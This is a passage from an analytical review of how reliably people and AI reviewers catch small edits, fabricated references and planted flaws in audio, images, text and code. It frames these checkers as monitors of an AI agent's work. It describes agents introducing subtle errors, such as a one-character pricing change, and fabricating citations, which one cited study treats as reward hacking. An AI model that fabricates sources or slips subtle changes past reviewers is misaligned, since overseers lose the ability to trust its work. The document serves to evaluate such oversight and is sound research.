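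The scoring rule may partly explain why complete fakes look much harder to catch than partial ones in these figures. The vote classed all five fully synthetic clips as partly synthetic, an outcome the rule made likely. A clip counted as authentic if a listener marked none of it, partly synthetic if they marked up to 70% of its length, and fully synthetic if they marked more. If a listener decided that the whole voice in a 12-second clip was artificial but marked only the 0.4 seconds that gave it away, about 3% of the clip, the rule would record "partly synthetic". In a partly synthetic clip, the same mark would count as correct even if it fell on a genuine word.

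By vote, listeners found at least something wrong with all five complete fakes and at least eight of the ten partial ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, they also rated the sound quality of the fully synthetic clips 1.15 points below that of the authentic ones, and the partly synthetic clips 0.72 below. Erscoi and Kinnunen conclude that people sensed a difference without acting on it. Another possible explanation is that few people who think a whole recording is fake will mark all of it when the instructions ask for portions.

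Listeners also marked more of the partial fakes as synthetic, so the scoring rule does not explain the whole difference. Accuracy on those clips was 56.1% overall, which fits the rates in the table only if about 55% of their windows were synthetic. Listeners therefore marked about 21% of all windows in partly synthetic clips, against 8.3% in fully synthetic ones. The researchers suggest that the genuine speech gave listeners a reference that made the synthetic speech stand out. An automatic detector that compares segments with their neighbours likewise has an advantage on partial fakes but misses complete ones. The joins between genuine and synthetic speech may also have drawn listeners' attention.

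An altered share of 55% is large, though. The one-word replacements in MIST alter 2.8% of a recording on average, and this experiment does not show that listeners would notice edits that small.

A better task would ask whether anything is fake before asking where. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, a study of 96 videos, uses a similar task. Crowd workers judge whether a video is authentic, and if they think it isn't, they say whether the sound, the picture or both were manipulated and give timestamps.

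### Earlier evidence on mixed speech

Erscoi and Kinnunen say earlier work shows that detection falls when genuine and synthetic speech are mixed. They cite *Partial Fake Speech Attacks in the Real World Using Deepfake Audio* (Alali and Theodorakopoulos, 2025), which surveyed 148 people about recordings in which a cloned voice had replaced one or a few words. Accuracy was 16% for unknown voices and 17.5% for known ones. When the altered speech accompanied a genuine video, accuracy was 24% if the speaker's face was close to the camera and 11% if it was far away. If people had to choose between "real" and "fake", guessing would have given about 50% accuracy, so most of them must have accepted the altered recordings as real.

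These figures are alarming for anyone who relies on human listeners, but they do not show that partial fakes are harder to detect than complete ones. Alali and Theodorakopoulos used partial fakes instead of complete ones, so the comparison has to come from other experiments. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), listeners identified 80% of the fully synthetic imitations of famous speakers. However, they heard each imitation next to a real sample of the same speaker, and the imitations came from an older program. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

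The two studies of mixed speech also measured different things, so their results, 8 out of 10 clips judged correctly and 16% accuracy, are less contradictory than they look. A majority vote of 47 people can be right about a clip that many of them individually misjudge.

### Pictures with the surroundings restored

Nebioglu and colleagues tested people as well as detectors on their inpainted photographs. They showed 153 participants from ten countries one picture at a time and asked whether it was real or AI-edited. Participants were right about 71.6% of the genuine photos and 63.8% of the standard inpainted ones, but only 56.2% of the edits after the researchers restored the original pixels around the edited region.

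Participants called 56.2% of the restored edits edited, about twice the 28.4% rate for genuine photos. The researchers describe 56.2% as 6.2 points above chance and close to guessing, but that comparison is misleading because it assumes participants would also call half of the genuine photos edited.

A measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime") takes both rates into account:

d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of genuine items called fake)

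The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who cannot tell fakes from genuine items has a d′ of 0, however suspicious they are. In this study, d′ fell from 0.92 to 0.73 when the surroundings were restored, so people kept most of their ability to tell the pictures apart.

This also counts against the researchers' claim that people and machines lose the same evidence "in lockstep". Restoring the surroundings cut the share of edits that Hive Moderation caught from 83% to 10%, but cut the share that people caught by less than eight points. People seem to use evidence that the restoration leaves in place, although they start with many more false alarms than Hive and so are not better monitors overall.

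The clues that viewers lost after restoration were mostly distortions in faces. Accuracy fell by 15.5 points on portraits, where inpainting tools often degrade an eye or a mouth outside the edited region. It fell by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points on indoor scenes without faces. Nebioglu and colleagues take this to mean that people can hardly perceive the restored edits in such scenes. But a small fall shows only that restoration made little difference there, which could happen whether people were catching most of the edits or very few.

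The study included no complete fakes. According to Mila's *Unmasking deepfakes with AI*, people detect only about half of the fake images from modern generators. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* reports that about 2,200 people rated 200 faces and did no better than chance. The figure for inpainted photos was higher, at 63.8%. This might be because complete fakes are harder to notice than edits, or because the inpainting came from older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, which might have fooled fewer people than newer ones would.

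### Partial and complete fakes in video

*FakeParts*, the video study whose detector scores mostly did not support its summary, makes a stronger claim about people. One version of its abstract says partial fakes reduce human accuracy by over 30% compared with traditional deepfakes, and another says by up to 26%. The published viewer results do not support either figure for partial fakes in general.

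| Kind of video | Share of judgements that called it fake |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 24.2% |
| Fully generated, average | 76.6% |
| Partial fakes, average | 70.0% |
| Object removed | 58.8% |
| Face swapped | 61.2% |
| Middle frames generated | 67.6% |
| Picture extended beyond its edges | 80.0% |
| Animal's colour changed | 98.3% |

The average drop is 6.6 percentage points, or about 9% of the rate for complete fakes. Object removal, the hardest category, is 17.8 points below the average for complete fakes, a relative drop of 23%. The largest relative drop, 28%, comes from comparing object removal with the most easily spotted type of complete fake, at 82.1%. "Up to 26%" is therefore near the most that a selective comparison could produce, and "over 30%" is more than any comparison could.

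Even the 6.6-point difference is uncertain. The main text describes 80 participants who each judged 20 clips, half of them genuine, which leaves about 800 judgements of fakes. If these were split evenly between partial and complete fakes, the difference would have a standard error of about 3 points. But the appendix lists 60 participants, and the main text describes the fakes as only partial, although the results cover both kinds.

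Detection of partial fakes varied by type of edit. Nearly everyone noticed the colour changes, but viewers missed about 40% of the object removals and face swaps, the categories closest to local edits. When viewers explained their verdicts, they mentioned jitter, odd eye or lip movements, mismatched shadows and impossible physics. Removing an object leaves nothing in its place that could move unnaturally. Deletions were also difficult for speech localizers, and removals for image localizers, so omissions may be hard for both people and machines to detect.

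### False alarms on genuine material

A person who grows more suspicious catches more fakes but also mistakes more genuine recordings for fakes. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, measured both rates in an online game with 1,768 participants. Players heard one clip at a time, guessed whether it was genuine, and then learned the right answer. Half of the clips were genuine. The study does not separate partial from complete fakes, but it repeats a 2021 study with the same game, so it shows how the balance between the two rates has changed.

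| Study | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 |
| Nebioglu and colleagues, standard inpainting | 63.8% | 28.4% | 0.92 |
| Nebioglu and colleagues, surroundings restored | 56.2% | 28.4% | 0.73 |
| *FakeParts*, fully generated | 76.6% | 24.2% | 1.43 |
| *FakeParts*, all partial fakes | 70.0% | 24.2% | 1.22 |
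| *FakeParts*, object removed | 58.8% | 24.2% | 0.92 |

(Nebioglu and colleagues give the d′ values for their own study. The others follow from the published rates.)

Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more distrustful of real speech but no worse at hearing the signs of synthesis. Their figures suggest that listeners have also become less able to tell real speech from fake. If listeners had kept their 2021 sensitivity and only become suspicious enough to reject 35.9% of genuine clips, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71.2%. The recordings had also changed, with 138 speech generators instead of 13 and new sources of genuine speech, so the decline may be due as much to the clips as to the listeners.

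Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, and 76.8% of those from flow-matching generators. That 15.5-point difference is more than twice the average gap between partial and complete fakes in *FakeParts*. An experiment that used different generators for its edits and its fabrications could therefore easily reverse which of the two appears harder to detect.

Unlike a manager reviewing an agent's work, Müller and Choong's listeners also knew to listen for fakes and got feedback after each answer, which gave them a chance to learn. Accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among people who had played more than 15 rounds, although those who kept playing may have been better to begin with.

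A warning alone can change people's answers. *Hello, It's Me* mentioned fake speech in the description of only one of its two survey versions, and listeners who read that version were significantly more sceptical of the imitations. This does not necessarily mean they were better at detecting fakes, because they may have been more sceptical of genuine clips too.

PsyPost's *experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes an experiment closer to ordinary viewing. One group watched a set of Tom Cruise videos, one of which was a deepfake, and the researchers asked afterwards only whether anything had seemed unusual. Another group knew in advance that at least one video was fake and had to pick it out. As the headline indicates, people were not good at spotting the deepfake even with the warning.

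Erscoi and Kinnunen varied the context more subtly, telling some listeners that the clips came from a promising new technology and others that they came from a malicious actor. They also labeled a random half of the clips "verified source". Neither cue had a reliable overall effect on accuracy, but every listener had already been told to listen for artificial speech, which probably limited the effect the cues could have. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a false label of this kind would be harmless in an office where nobody expects a fake.

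### Wrong words in familiar sentences

People in all these experiments look or listen for traces of generation. They could also notice that a statement is false, which would work even if the edit left no trace. Psychologists have used what they call *semantic illusions* to study how often people fail to notice false statements.

Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's and had only one name to check. The illusion depends on how well the false name fits. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure. Few people overlook the error if the question names Nixon instead, although that also changes only one word.

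Song and Schwarz varied only the typeface in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (2008). When the Moses question was easy to read, 88% of participants missed the error, compared with 53% when it was hard to read. Later attempts to improve people's reasoning with hard-to-read fonts have had mixed results, so the effect of typeface is less certain than the illusion itself. If it holds, the fluent prose that agents write would make a wrong name easier to miss.

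Warnings do not remove the illusion either. Reder and Kusbit (1991), in *Locus of the Moses Illusion*, told participants that some questions contained a wrong term and asked them to reply "can't say" to those. People still answered many of the faulty questions as if they were sound. Another group, asked to ignore the wrong term and answer the intended question, found this easier. Readers seem to accept a sentence if it roughly matches what they know, so a reviewer who knows the correct name may still approve a report that contains the wrong one.

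## Single changed claims in written text

A changed word in a text file looks like any other word, so a checker has to rely on the sentence's meaning, the surrounding text, and any original version or source it can consult.

### How much one changed sentence counts

Even a checker that has both versions of a text must decide whether a change matters. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven language models judge this. It altered one sentence in passages of 1 to 19 sentences from Wikipedia and had each model score the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 100. Because the models saw both versions, the scores show how much weight each model gave a change, but not whether it would have found the change in the altered version alone.

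A program made one of three changes: it inserted "not", as in "Caesar was not a Roman general", replaced a name, place or date with another from the same article, or swapped "and" with "or". All seven models scored negations lowest, replaced names higher, and swaps of "and" and "or" highest. This order makes sense because a negation asserts the opposite, while a new name keeps the statement but changes what it is about. But the models may have responded partly to the word "not" itself, which every negation added.

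The models differed much more in how far apart they placed the three changes. The gap between a negation and an "and/or" swap was 37 points for the older GPT-4o, 15 for Gemma 4, and only 5 or 6 for the three GPT-5.6 models.

Scores also rose as the passage grew, because the altered sentence became a smaller share of it. If similarity followed the share of unchanged sentences, a passage of k sentences would score 100(k − 1)/k, which is 50 for two sentences and 90 for ten. GPT-4o's scores were below this value at nearly every length. The scores from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash were above it at every length, so on average these models treated the altered sentence as partly intact.

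Comparing a text with its original removes dilution, but reducing the comparison to one similarity score reintroduces it. Suppose a company accepts an agent's revision whenever a model scores its similarity to the original at 90 or more. When one sentence was negated in passages of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or more, so the company would accept nearly all of them. GPT-4o scored only 16% of pairs that high.

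The position of a change made little difference for most models. When the surrounding text was the original, five of the seven models scored early and late changes within about a point of each other. GPT-4o and Gemma scored early changes lower, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points respectively. Removing the scoring guide from the prompt reduced Gemma's gap to 0.9 points, so the effect depends on the instructions as well as the model.

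A monitor often has to judge a claim without seeing its earlier wording. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven mostly small models grade whether scientific claims went further than their evidence allowed. The researchers then edited the claims. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others made a claim more certain, for example by deleting "may". Three people confirmed which edits made a claim overreach.

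Chen and colleagues set each model's threshold so that harmless edits, such as reordering clauses, changed its verdict at most 10% of the time. The average was 5.5%. At those thresholds, the overreaching edits changed the verdict 32% of the time. Strengthened quantifiers changed it in 44.5% of cases and removed hedges in only 21%. An agent summarising a study would therefore run less risk by dropping "may" than by turning "some" into "all". (A model might also register a change that is too slight to alter its verdict, which this measure would count as a miss.)

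### Errors planted in research papers

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find an error in a full paper without seeing the original. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 list a paper's main claims and then alter the text to undermine one of them. This gave them 713 papers from a 2025 machine learning conference, each with one planted error.

One of the papers studies reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's work. In the original, a bid doubles the score that matches a reviewer to a paper. In the altered version, a bid adds 0.1 to the score. At a typical text similarity of 0.52, a bid raises the score from 0.26 to 0.52 in the original but only to 0.36 in the altered version. The new formula looks reasonable, but it makes bids too weak to support the paper's claim that colluders obtained up to 30% of the papers they wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed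 four suspicious passages and missed the formula, while Grok 4 listed seven, with the formula sixth.

Each model could return up to ten passages, ranked by importance. The table shows how often the planted error was among them.

| Model | First passage | Top three | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
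| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Part of GPT-5 and DeepSeek's lead comes from extra guesses, since they typically returned nine passages and the others returned four or five. The test included no unaltered papers, so it did not measure a false-alarm rate.

The errors were also harder than average by design, because Xi and colleagues discarded any error that a model could find again after planting it. This left only 7% of the errors GPT-5 had planted. But a model got credit for pointing to the right passage, even if it didn't explain the error. The automatic scoring agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases.

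All five models date from 2025, and newer ones have done better on similar tests. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, and GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of them with a single prompt. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), GPT-5.5 found 71 of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Better models probably explain some of the improvement over 39.1%, but neither test selected its errors the way FLAWS did, so the figures don't show how much.

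The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all deletions. One removed a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A deletion in text leaves no false statement to notice, so the reviewer has to know what a complete paper would contain. Deletions were also hard to locate in speech and images.

The systems Litvak tested missed different errors, so together they caught 93. Pooling their comments would also pool their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on the ten papers.

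Planted errors may also differ from the ones people make. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) contains 384 real inconsistencies that reviewers found in papers, such as a figure that didn't match the text. The best of 21 models from 2025 or earlier answered 53.9% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

### Asking for specific errors

Researchers have known since 2023 that a model asked to "review the paper" finds fewer flaws than one asked to look for errors. Xi and colleagues cite an early test of this on 13 papers and compare it with evidence that people judge each criterion less well when judging several at once.

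Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations and general matters such as contradictions between sections. The AI reviewers received either a general prompt, which asked for a referee's report in one sentence, or a specific prompt, which described what to check and how in 978 lines. The table gives the share of planted errors found with each prompt.

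| Reviewer | Astrophysics, general | Astrophysics, specific | Machine learning, general | Machine learning, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

Claude Code is an agent that can run programs, and here it used Claude Opus 4.7. The prompt seems to have mattered because the specific version led the agent to run code. In the records from the astrophysics papers, it read each paper and replied when given the general prompt, but wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations when given the specific one. It could have run such scripts with either prompt.

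The prompt's length doesn't seem to explain the benefit. With a concise version of the specific instructions, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors, more than with the full 978-line version, although it did slightly worse on machine learning.

On unaltered machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 made fewer clearly false criticisms with the specific prompt than with the general one (9 versus 12), but they made up a larger share of its criticisms (13% of 69 versus 9% of 131). The share rose because the specific prompt also produced fewer general comments, which are rarely wrong.

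OpenAIReview, a system from Nguyen and colleagues, goes through a paper one passage at a time, applying a fixed list of checks and keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. This raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 59.8% to 71.6%. Dividing up the work doesn't always help. Another system, 'coarse, gives each section to a separate agent and then filters the comments. Grok-4.1-Fast found 12.8% of the errors with this system, compared with 31.4% with a single prompt.

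Zubeldia and colleagues also graded the errors by severity, from a changed second decimal place to percentages that add up to more than 100. Every capable system found more of the severe errors. Speech detectors, by contrast, did about equally well whether or not an edit reversed the meaning, because they detect signs that audio was generated. A reviewer that checks content has a better chance of catching the edits that matter most, although the three best systems missed 27% to 43% of the subtle errors.

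### Whether the surrounding text exposes the edit

An edit should be easier to catch if it contradicts genuine text nearby. For example, a claim that O'Hare is not busier than Midway conflicts with an article that calls O'Hare an airline hub, but not with an article about a film. Aksoy and colleagues tested part of this idea by placing the altered sentence among sentences from an unrelated article. Similarity scores rose in 19 of 21 combinations of model and type of change, by up to 9.7 points.

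The results fit this explanation, especially as negations generally showed the largest rise. They also fit a simpler one, that a sentence matters less to a passage about another subject. Because the models were given both versions, the experiment can't show that context helps a checker find an edit.

OpenAIReview's results are more direct evidence. Its largest gains were on errors in prose. Detection of faulty reasoning rose from 36.8% to 68.4%, while detection of local changes to equations improved less. This is the expected pattern if the running summary helps a model notice conflicts between distant passages, although the system's list of checks may also have contributed.

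Context helps less when the editor has made the rest of the text consistent with the edit. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) gave 12 models calculations of the kind hospitals use for radiation treatment, and half of the calculations contained a planted error. The models saw every step of a colleague's working in some tests and only the final result in others. Each error carried through to the later steps, so the rest of the working did not contradict it.

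Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors, most of them large, with at most 4% false alarms, whether or not they saw the working. Hiding the working significantly increased false alarms for four of the other seven models.

In another test, the only error was a missing correction for distance. Three weaker models accepted 16 to 18 of the 20 faulty worksheets. One of them, GPT-6 Luna, had applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations. It could produce the right answer and still accept the wrong one, like people who know that the ark was Noah's but accept a question that says it was Moses's. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, made the correction in all 20 of its own calculations but accepted 6 of 20 wrong results when it saw only the final number.

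### Invented references

References allow a closer comparison of local edits and fabrications, because an edited reference and an invented one have the same length and format. An agent can invent an entire reference or change a word in the title of a real one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports a hand count of 100 fabricated citations in NeurIPS 2025 papers, of which 66 were complete inventions and 27 had only some details corrupted.

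Language models often produce such references when asked for sources. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate but answered only about half the time.

Reading a fabricated reference without looking it up gives little evidence that it is fake. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes how models pair a well-known journal with a title it never published, or combine surnames from the right field into a new list of authors. Each part looks correct, and only a search for the whole reference shows that it doesn't exist.

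*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on genuine references and 14 kinds of false ones, including complete inventions, titles with one or two words changed, and real papers assigned to the wrong conference. A DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication. Some of the results follow.

| Checker | False references caught | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
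| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

The last row combines a rule-based program with a model that examines only the uncertain cases. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its result as an upper bound.

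False alarms make the other checkers less useful. If 10 of 1,000 references were false, Claude Opus 4.7 would catch about 9 of them and flag about 152 genuine ones, so only about one flag in 18 would be correct.

With database searches, GPT-5.1 caught more false references but also raised more false alarms, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. A search can fail to match a genuine work because the database lacks it or the reference is untidy. *CiteAudit* (2026) finds that existing checkers often make mistakes on references that aren't in a clean standard format. A model acting as judge rejected as false 60% of the top findings that another checker, *sciwrite-lint* (2026), produced on real papers. Most of those errors came from searching by title when a reference had no DOI.

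*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) separates fabricated references from unverifiable ones. Of 40,840 citations written by models, it classed 21.7% as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. It counted a legal case missing from the main database it used as unverifiable, because the absence didn't prove the case was invented.

The overall rates in HALLMARK combine fabrications with small changes, so they don't show which is harder to catch. The answer probably depends on the checker. When Kim and colleagues changed how they scored real works cited inaccurately, a different checker ranked first, so the checkers must differ in how they handle small changes relative to fabrications. For a person, the two can take equal effort to check. HALLMARK puts near-miss titles and realistic fabrications in the same top tier of human effort, while a single lookup exposes a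 made-up DOI.

### Real sources, misreported

An agent can also cite a real paper correctly but misstate what it found. Looking up the citation won't reveal the error, so the checker has to read the source. Some of the citation errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted misstated findings in this way, ranging from a slightly misquoted value to a reversed conclusion.

On the astrophysics papers, the paper's own system, Skepthical, caught 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. Skepthical has to retrieve and read the cited papers. Claude Code could have retrieved them too, but its records show it never did. On the machine learning papers, Skepthical caught 53.3%, and three systems that weren't required to read the sources caught 58% to 60%. The models' general knowledge seems to cover that literature better, and more of the errors there could be caught with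 general knowledge, such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper.

These rates are not comparable with those for false references in HALLMARK, because Zubeldia and colleagues count false alarms as a share of all criticisms a system makes, while Kim and colleagues count them as a share of genuine references.

Access to the source also matters in other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a benchmark of 6,350 miscitations, on which models were almost perfect when they could read the cited paper and 66% to 80% accurate when it was behind a paywall. Even full access would not expose an invented study that had been published, because the reference would be real and the source would match the agent's claim.

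## Small flaws in program code

Programmers usually keep every version of their code in a system that can list the lines that differ between any two versions. They call this list a *diff*. Like any comparison with a trusted original, a diff shows exactly where an edit is, but the reviewer still has to work out what the edit does.

Suppose an online shop gives 10% off orders of 100 euros or more. Its code charges the full price if `total < 100` and applies the discount otherwise. An agent asked to tidy the pricing file changes the condition to `total <= 100`. The diff shows one line removed and an almost identical line added. A customer who spends exactly 100 euros now pays 100 instead of 90, and nobody else's price changes.

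The diff doesn't show that this is a mistake. If the shop's rule were "more than 100 euros", the new line would correct an error in the old one. The reviewer needs to know the intended rule, and may also have to read unchanged code, such as an earlier step that subtracts vouchers from the total.

The reviewer can also run the program. But orders of 50 and 150 euros cost the same in both versions, so tests that use only those amounts will pass. Only a test with an order of exactly 100 euros will reveal the change.

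### Finding real security flaws

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 265 real changes to nine widely used programs, including Firefox and OpenSSL. All but seven of these changes had introduced a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The other seven were attempted repairs that left one in place. For most cases, the researchers confirmed the flaw by running the same input on three versions of the program, from before the change, after the change and after a later repair. The input had to cause the failure only in the version with the flaw.

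Each reviewer received the diff, the programmer's description of the change and the full source code, with no hint about the flaw. An AI judge gave credit only if the reviewer explained the actual flaw. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Reviewer | Flaw explained | Only other problems reported | Nothing reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 (78.1%) | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 202 (76.2%) | 49 | 14 |
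| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 (74.0%) | 63 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 148 (55.8%) | 76 | 41 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 (32.5%) | 126 | 53 |

In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong problem. One nine-line change to the download tool curl left the program holding the address of memory that it would later release and might then use again. All eight reviewers reported something in that file, but four described the memory as leaked, meaning never released, and the three GPT models called the line a logic error. A programmer who followed either diagnosis could have left the real flaw in place.

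The number of files a reviewer had to understand mattered more than the size of the change. Reviewers explained 69.6% of flaws that involved one file but only 38.5% of those that involved five or more, and the gap persisted among changes of similar size. They also did worse on logic errors (51.5%) than on memory-handling errors (73.1%). The discount mistake is a logic error because the program runs normally but charges the wrong price.

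Each flawed change had a repaired version, but the reviews of the repaired versions can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. The judge credited a report only if it described the original flaw and that flaw was present in the code under review. Repaired code never meets the second condition, so the judge could only count zero detections there. Seven of the eight reviewers reported 4% to 31% fewer problems after the repair.

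*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, by Yang, He and colleagues (2026), covers ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of 1,000 known bugs within its first five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, from earlier in 2026, found 47.7%. Bugs visible in the diff were easier to catch than those that depended on other code, and larger diffs made detection harder. Program size had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for diff size. Other changes submitted with a flaw therefore hide it more than untouched code does.

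The researchers chose these bugs so that human reviewers had caught half before the code went into use and the other half were found later. Adding the best AI reviewer's findings would have raised the share caught before use from 50% to 82.1%.

### Rejecting a change for the wrong reason

A reviewer can reject a harmful change without noticing what makes it harmful. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens using MalPR-Bench, a collection of 89 harmful changes and 50 benign controls. Each control contains the complete repair for one of the harmful changes. For each harmful change, the researchers wrote down in advance which flaw a reviewer should name and what evidence would establish it.

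They compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with their own system, PRGuard, on 31 of the harmful changes. CodeRabbit blocked 24 but named the flaw in only 16. PRGuard, running on a DeepSeek model, blocked 22 and named the flaw in 22. The comparison comes out differently when the results are split by where the changes came from.

| Reviewer | 19 from project histories: blocked | Flaw named | 12 discovered by PRGuard: blocked | Flaw named |
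|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 14 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek | 12 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

PRGuard named more flaws than CodeRabbit only in the 12 cases that PRGuard itself had discovered while running on a different model. In the other 19, the two systems named the same number. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that PRGuard is better. It is stronger evidence that a rejection can be misleading, because six of CodeRabbit's ten rejections in those 19 cases were for something other than the known flaw.

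PRGuard blocked four of the 50 benign controls with DeepSeek and five with GPT-5.5. CodeRabbit blocked none, but it reviewed only six. In a larger test that excluded its own discoveries, PRGuard with DeepSeek blocked 49 of 63 harmful changes. If 10 of 1,000 changes were harmful, PRGuard would, at its DeepSeek rates, block about 8 of them and about 79 of the 990 harmless changes. The rate of false blocks could differ for routine changes, since the controls were all security repairs.

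Deletions were hard to catch in speech, images and text, but a diff lists every deleted line. In 37 of the harmful changes, the researchers had removed an existing security check, and PRGuard identified the flaw every time with both models. In another seven, a repair lacked a check it needed, so the diff showed no deleted line. PRGuard identified the flaw in only three of these. A reviewer can notice a missing check only by knowing that it belongs there, perhaps because similar code elsewhere has one.

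### A flawed function and its repaired twin

In a stricter test, a model separately checks two nearly identical functions (short, named units of a program), one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. The model gets the pair right only if it flags the flawed version and clears the fixed one, so a model that flags everything gets no pairs right.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran this test with seven models on six collections of pairs. No model got more than 25.4% of the pairs right on any collection. The results below are from the largest collection, with a coin flip for comparison.

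| Model | Flawed functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | Pairs right | Pairs exactly backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 83.8% | 11.1% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.4% | 56.7% | 25.4% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.0% | 55.2% | 17.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51.3% | 44.5% | 10.2% | 3.4% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

GPT-5.2 caught a very high share of the flawed functions, but it also flagged most of the repaired ones. Its F1 of 0.67 was the highest of the seven models, and the same score a program would get by flagging every function. A coin flip gets more pairs right than GPT-5.2, but it gets as many backwards as right, so a fairer score is the share of pairs right minus the share backwards (the last two columns). By that measure, all four models beat the coin flip, by at most 22 points.

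The models mostly judged the code shared by the flawed and repaired versions, and the repair seldom changed their verdict. This sometimes happened even though evidence of the difference was available. For a wider group of open models, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations and used them to rank the two functions in each pair. Among pairs of similar length, the typical classifier ranked the flawed version as more suspicious 78% of the time. It worked mainly when the repair had added code, so it may have learned to recognize repairs more than unsafe code.

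The test is also harder than a real review because the models saw one function without the rest of the program, and some flaws depend on how other code calls it. The low scores also conflict with *TREAT* (2025), which reports that GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of pairs right on PrimeVul, one of the collections on which Cichoń and Dmitruk's seven models got only 7% to 18% right. Until someone explains that difference, the low scores should not be taken as a limit on what models can do.

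Models can also reach a correct verdict on code through incorrect reasoning, as they did for 30.3% of their correct verdicts on functions in *Beyond True or False* (2026).

### Planting faults to test the tests

Programmers can measure how well their tests catch small flaws by adding such flaws on purpose. In *mutation testing*, a program makes many copies of the code, each with one small fault, such as `<` changed to `<=`. It then runs the tests on every copy, or *mutant*. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one test that passed on the original code fails on the mutant. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) defines the mutation score as the share of mutants killed.

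Suppose the shop's pricing code yields 40 mutants and the tests kill 26, a score of 65%. Two of the 14 survivors behave exactly like the original. For example, if prices are always whole euros, `total <= 99` means the same as `total < 100`, so no test can distinguish them. Leaving those two out gives 26 of 38, or 68%. Adding a test for an order of exactly 100 euros kills three more, including the discount mistake, and raises the score to 76%.

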